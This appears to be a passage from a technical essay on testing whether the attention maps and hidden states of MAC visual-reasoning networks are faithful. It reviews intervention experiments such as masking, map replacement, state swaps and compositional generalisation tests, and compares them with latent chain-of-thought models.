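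After changing a step, the experimenter has to run the later steps again. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on language models that reason in hidden vectors, defines an intervention as replacing the state at one step and recomputing every state after it. The experimenter also has to predict how the change will affect the answer before seeing the result, because a person can fit almost any outcome to a sequence of attention maps afterwards.

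### Four tests for a MAC cell

| Test | Change at step $i$ | Prediction if the step is inspectable |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the attended regions | Set the largest region weights to zero and rescale the rest, then do the same with equally many random regions | The answer changes far more often than with random regions |
| Replace the region map | Insert a map of the object that the CLEVR program selects, or a random map | Correct maps repair some wrong answers, and random maps spoil right ones |
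| Swap the control state | Keep the image, but use $c_i$ from another question | The network looks for what the other question's step was looking for, and the answer follows |
| Swap the memory state | Keep the question, but use $m_i$ from another image | Later steps continue as if they had found the other image's object |

Blanking out an object in the picture also removes it from the vectors of neighbouring regions, while zeroing the weights leaves those vectors unchanged. If the answer stays the same when the weights are zeroed but changes when the object is blanked out, information about the object was probably reaching the memory through regions that looked irrelevant on the map.

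An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the masked step had no effect, though. In the earlier example with a red ball, a blue cube and a green ball, removing the cube from the first region map leaves each ball with half the weight. The memory then holds an average of the two balls, and the second step looks for a ball to the left of that. Its weights are now 0.65 for the red ball, 0.10 for the cube and 0.25 for the green ball. The answer is probably still "red", although the red ball's weight has fallen from 0.85. It is therefore better to record the later maps and the answer's probability as well as the answer.

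The control swap could use two questions about the same picture, "What color is the ball left of the cube?" and "What color is the ball left of the cylinder?" Suppose step 1 attends to "cube" in the first and "cylinder" in the second. If the cylinder question's $c_1$ replaces the cube question's and the later control states stay the same, the network should give the color of the ball left of the cylinder. If it still gives the color of the ball left of the cube, the vector for "ball" at step 2 may have carried information from the rest of the cube question. A finer test would swap only that vector and keep every attention weight fixed. The word maps would then be identical, so a person relying on them would expect the same answer.

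The memory swap can distinguish three explanations. Suppose the question is "What color is the ball that is the same size as the cube?" One image has a large cube, a large red ball and a small green ball, so the answer is "red". The other has a small cube, a large blue ball and a small yellow ball, so the answer is "yellow". After the network has attended to the cube in both images, the swap puts the memory from the second image's run into the first's. If the steps are inspectable, the network should answer "green", because the memory should now hold a small cube and the next step should look for a small ball. "Yellow" would mean that the memory already contained the second image's answer, although the attention map showed only the cube. "Red" would suggest that the later steps didn't need the memory.

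A brief search found no study that ran either swap on a trained MAC network, or that masked or replaced its region maps, though such studies may exist. The closest to a memory swap is an experiment by Wang and colleagues on OCCAM, a variant of MAC. They wrote a single object into the memory and recorded the read unit's scores, but not answers to questions.

### Removing objects from the input

Reich and colleagues ran each network on every question once with all the detected objects, once with only the relevant ones, and once with only the irrelevant ones. A network passes a question if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. The table gives percentages for MAC and three other networks. BottomUp, which later papers call UpDown, attends to the picture only once. MMN and VLR work out a program of reasoning steps from the question.

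| Network | Accuracy, all objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.20 | 58.12 | 44.33 | 22.59 |
| BottomUp | 57.99 | 58.51 | 44.32 | 25.44 |
| MMN | 68.23 | 64.37 | 43.93 | 28.22 |
| VLR | 57.39 | 61.29 | 35.99 | 36.23 |

MAC had the lowest pass rate of all the systems tested. Even among the questions it answered correctly, only about a quarter passed. It did slightly worse than BottomUp, so these results give no sign that separating control from memory makes a network rely more on the right objects.

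The absolute numbers probably understate how well the networks are grounded. Without the relevant objects, even a perfectly grounded network has to guess, so on a yes-or-no question it will repeat its original answer about half the time and fail. Reich and colleagues also point out that the annotations can be incomplete. For a question about the colour of a footballer's shirt, they may list only one player as relevant when teammates in the picture wear the same shirt.

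MAC seems to be more accurate on passing questions than on failing ones. Reich and colleagues also tested it on questions for which the usual links between question and answer no longer held. Their ratios of right to wrong answers imply that MAC got about 44% of the passing questions right, compared with 31% of the failing ones. The gap was much smaller on ordinary test questions, where it got 59% and 54% right.

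This test does not use MAC's maps, so it can't establish whether they are faithful. But Reich and colleagues compared attention with the test's results in another network, BottomUp. The most attended objects matched the relevant ones 60.9% of the time on questions that passed and 26.6% on questions that failed. At least in that network, attention gave some indication of whether the answer depended on the right objects.

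### Regions that count against the answer

A network may need to attend to an object that makes its answer less likely. To answer "Are there more cubes than spheres?", it has to take the spheres into account, even though each sphere makes "yes" less likely.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most attended input works against the answer. They removed that input, $x^*$, and calculated how much the probability of the network's original answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

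$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, the network became more confident without the input. This is called a faithfulness violation. With raw attention weights, it happened in about 40% of cases for both BottomUp and the transformer LXMERT. One would expect about 50% if the most attended region had no systematic connection with the answer. However, the test counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny increase in confidence counts as much as a large one.

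These violations are a problem for anyone who treats the bright regions as reasons for the answer, but much less so for anyone who takes a map to show only where the network attended. As a fairly simple remedy, Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which indicates whether more attention there would raise or lower the answer's probability. On a dataset of questions about photographs, this reduced violations from 40% to 6%. They did not test MAC, but a MAC display could use the same calculation to show supporting and opposing regions in different colours.

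### Replacing the map

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, replaced the attention maps of a trained BottomUp network. Random maps lowered its accuracy by 7.39% and correct maps raised it by 8.00%, so the network uses its attention maps.

The modest drop in performance with random attention maps is weak evidence about how much the network uses its map. Chen and colleagues drew the random weights from a uniform distribution, which spreads attention over all the objects. The network therefore still received a rough average of everything in the picture, including the object it needed. A better control would be the map from another question about the same picture, which is as concentrated as the original map but usually focused on a different object.

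Inserting correct attention maps into a MAC network could also give misleading results. Chen and colleagues examined, without altering them, the maps of a MAC network that attended to detected objects. The maps at all its steps best matched the objects needed for the third or fourth reasoning operation and left out those needed earlier. Forcing such a network to attend to the earlier objects might lower its accuracy because its later steps had never learned to use them. That drop would show that the network doesn't follow the expected procedure, but its original maps could still be faithful.

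*Understanding Attention for Vision-and-Language Tasks* (2022) changes the formula for the attention scores in MAC's read unit, but it doesn't test whether a different attention map for the same question would change the answer.

### New pairs of objects

If a MAC step is a reusable operation, such as finding whatever a word names, it should also work in combinations that never occurred in training. Testing this doesn't require access to the network's internal states.

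*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset called SQOOP for this purpose. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first object with only one second object, and the test questions use all the other pairs. A network that has learned to find an A and a B separately should answer correctly when a question pairs them for the first time.

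MAC got 13.67% of the hardest test questions wrong on average, compared with 0.17% of the training questions. Its error rate was 9.21% when each first object had two partners in training, and 0.53% when each had 18. Results on the hardest version varied widely between training runs, and in three of 15 runs MAC's error rate was only about 0.5%.

Bahdanau and colleagues found that the word maps of the successful runs were different. For every question, one step focused strongly on the first object word, $X$, and another on the second, $Y$. They measured this with

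$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}} \; \max_{k} \; \frac{cv_{k,w}}{1 - cv_{k,R}}$$

where $cv_{k,w}$ is the weight on word $w$ at step $k$, and $R$ is the relation word. The division leaves out whatever attention went to the relation. Suppose the step that attends most to $X$ gives it 0.72 and gives the relation 0.2. Its value is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. If the best value for $Y$ is 0.5, then $\kappa$ is 0.5. Perfect generalisation always came with a $\kappa$ close to 1.

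This is strong evidence that MAC's word maps carry useful information. Someone looking at them could have ruled out many of the runs that would fail on new pairs, even though all the runs answered the training questions almost perfectly. But the result is a correlation, and the questions have only three words.

Bahdanau and colleagues also tried something close to replacing the word maps. They built a version of MAC in which the first half of the steps always focused on $X$ and the second half on $Y$. It did worse than the successful runs of ordinary MAC, even though its word maps were what a person would want to see. They suspect that the fixed word weights interacted badly with the attention over the image. Another possible reason is that no step focused on the relation word, so information about the relation had to arrive some other way. The maps were fixed during training, so this wasn't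 an intervention on a trained network.

Longer networks did better on the hardest version, with an error rate of 28.67% for one step and 9.11% for 24. This may be because more steps make it more likely that some step will focus on each word. The result complicates the case for short networks, at least for the word maps.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports that MAC generalised worse when the pictures had fewer objects, whereas FiLM generalised better.

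### Familiar phrases in new places

Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with full CLEVR questions in *CLOSURE*. CLEVR includes phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", but only in certain kinds of question. The CLOSURE dataset puts these matching phrases into other kinds of question, where CLEVR uses only phrases about position. All the words and operations in the new questions already appear in CLEVR.

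The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for module networks that received the correct program for each question. The modules pass on a whole grid of features in one and a single vector in the other.

| New use of a matching phrase | MAC, closest CLEVR questions | MAC, CLOSURE | Grid modules, CLOSURE | Vector modules, CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a position phrase | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
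| Inside a position phrase | 98.8 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| In a comparison | 99.2 | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| In a comparison, with a position phrase | 98.9 | 66.2 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Joined by "and" to a position phrase | 98.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| Joined by "or" to a simple phrase | 95.3 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| Joined by "or" to a position phrase | 91.6 | 70.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

MAC did much worse in six of the seven tests. The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so its 65% accuracy on them is not far above guessing. These figures come from a reimplementation, but the original code gave similar results overall, with lower scores on the "or" questions and a higher one on the "and" questions. Training on 36 examples of each new kind of question helped a lot, but in most of the tests MAC was still less accurate than on the closest CLEVR questions.

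So MAC had not learned "find something the same size" as an operation it could use anywhere. If someone saw a step attend to "same size" and then to the right object, they would have been wrong to conclude that the step performed this operation in general. The step might still have performed it on that question, since a network can have a readable procedure that works only on familiar questions.

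Poor generalisation is weak evidence that a network's steps are unreadable, because systems with explicit steps can generalise poorly too. The grid modules had the correct programs and a separate module for each operation, but their accuracy also fell in six of the seven tests. Another system, NS-VQA, turns each question into a program and executes it exactly, so anyone can read every step. It got only 33.3% of the "and" questions right because it generated the wrong programs.

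MAC's word maps could help locate the fault. If they looked right on the new comparisons, the fault would most likely be in the read unit or the contextual word vectors.

### State swaps in models that reason in hidden vectors

Some newer language models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of writing it out. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly feeds its last hidden vector back in as its next input. Training doesn't supervise these vectors directly, so interpreting them is difficult in much the same way as interpreting MAC's memory state.

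*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a close counterpart of the memory swap on such a model. The experiment used pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate results, and therefore different answers. It replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the other problem. When this was done at the marker that opens the hidden reasoning, the model gave the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% and 71.5% at the next two positions, but only 0.5% by the fifth hidden step, and the effect had vanished by the sixth.

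The answer therefore did depend on the intermediate result, but only through the early steps. Not every hidden step contributed to the answer, and the same could be true of a MAC network with 12 steps.

The curve would have a different shape in MAC. A transformer's later positions can draw directly on earlier ones, so a swap at a late position may have no effect. In MAC, information from the image can reach the answer only through the final memory, so if two runs share a question, swapping their memories after the last step must swap their answers. Swapping their starting memories does nothing, because the starting memory is the same for every image. The rise in the rate of swapped answers between these two points would be the useful result, since a sharp rise at one step would suggest that the decisive information entered the memory there.

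The effect of changing a state also depends on what replaces it. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), setting the hidden state to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, but replacing it with a random vector of the same length lowered accuracy by only 9.5 percentage points. Skipping the hidden step lowered it by 19.0 points. The paper concludes that the step is causally important, which seems right for some problems, but on most of them the correct answer evidently didn't depend on the vector's particular contents. Zeroing may have been so harmful mainly because the model had never encountered a vector like that. This is a good reason to test MAC's memory by substituting states from real images instead of erasing it.

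### Masking in a newer visual model

In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) ran the masking test on DLR, a vision-language model. DLR writes down something it needs to check in the image, retrieves 32 hidden vectors by attending to the image, and then writes what follows from them. It can repeat this several times before answering. On a benchmark of fine visual details, DLR scored 83.8% with nothing masked, 77.7% with random regions masked, and 36.5% with the same number of its most attended regions masked.

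The difference is very large, as we would expect if the steps were inspectable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attention faithfully captures the regions critical to the answer. But the result doesn't establish that the answer depended on the hidden vectors. The language model also receives the image directly, so if the mask covered the picture itself, it removed the evidence from both routes. Training also rewarded the model for matching its attention to another model's map of the relevant regions. An attention map that marks the necessary evidence will pass this test even if the model got that evidence another way. Zeroing the attention weights while leaving the picture intact would separate the two routes in both DLR and MAC.

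### What each kind of model can display

DLR's written checks are easier to understand than MAC's word maps, because a sentence preserves word order and can state a relation such as "left of". But a word map is part of MAC's computation, since its weights determine the control state exactly. DLR's sentences also influence what it does next, but the hidden vectors between the sentences can't be read exactly in this way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors are harder to read than the crops and sketches that some other models produce.

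Looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, are more like MAC. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies one called Huginn, which repeats a group of four blocks. With 16 repetitions, it produces 68 successive hidden states. The study decodes them with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which words that state makes most likely, and the coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's final blocks.

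Decoding of this kind would complement MAC's region maps, because it can suggest what a state contains, while the maps show where information came from. Applying MAC's output unit to earlier memory states would serve as a coda lens, but it could produce only CLEVR's 28 answers, such as "brown" or "cube". It could not give an object's position, which the next step often depends on.
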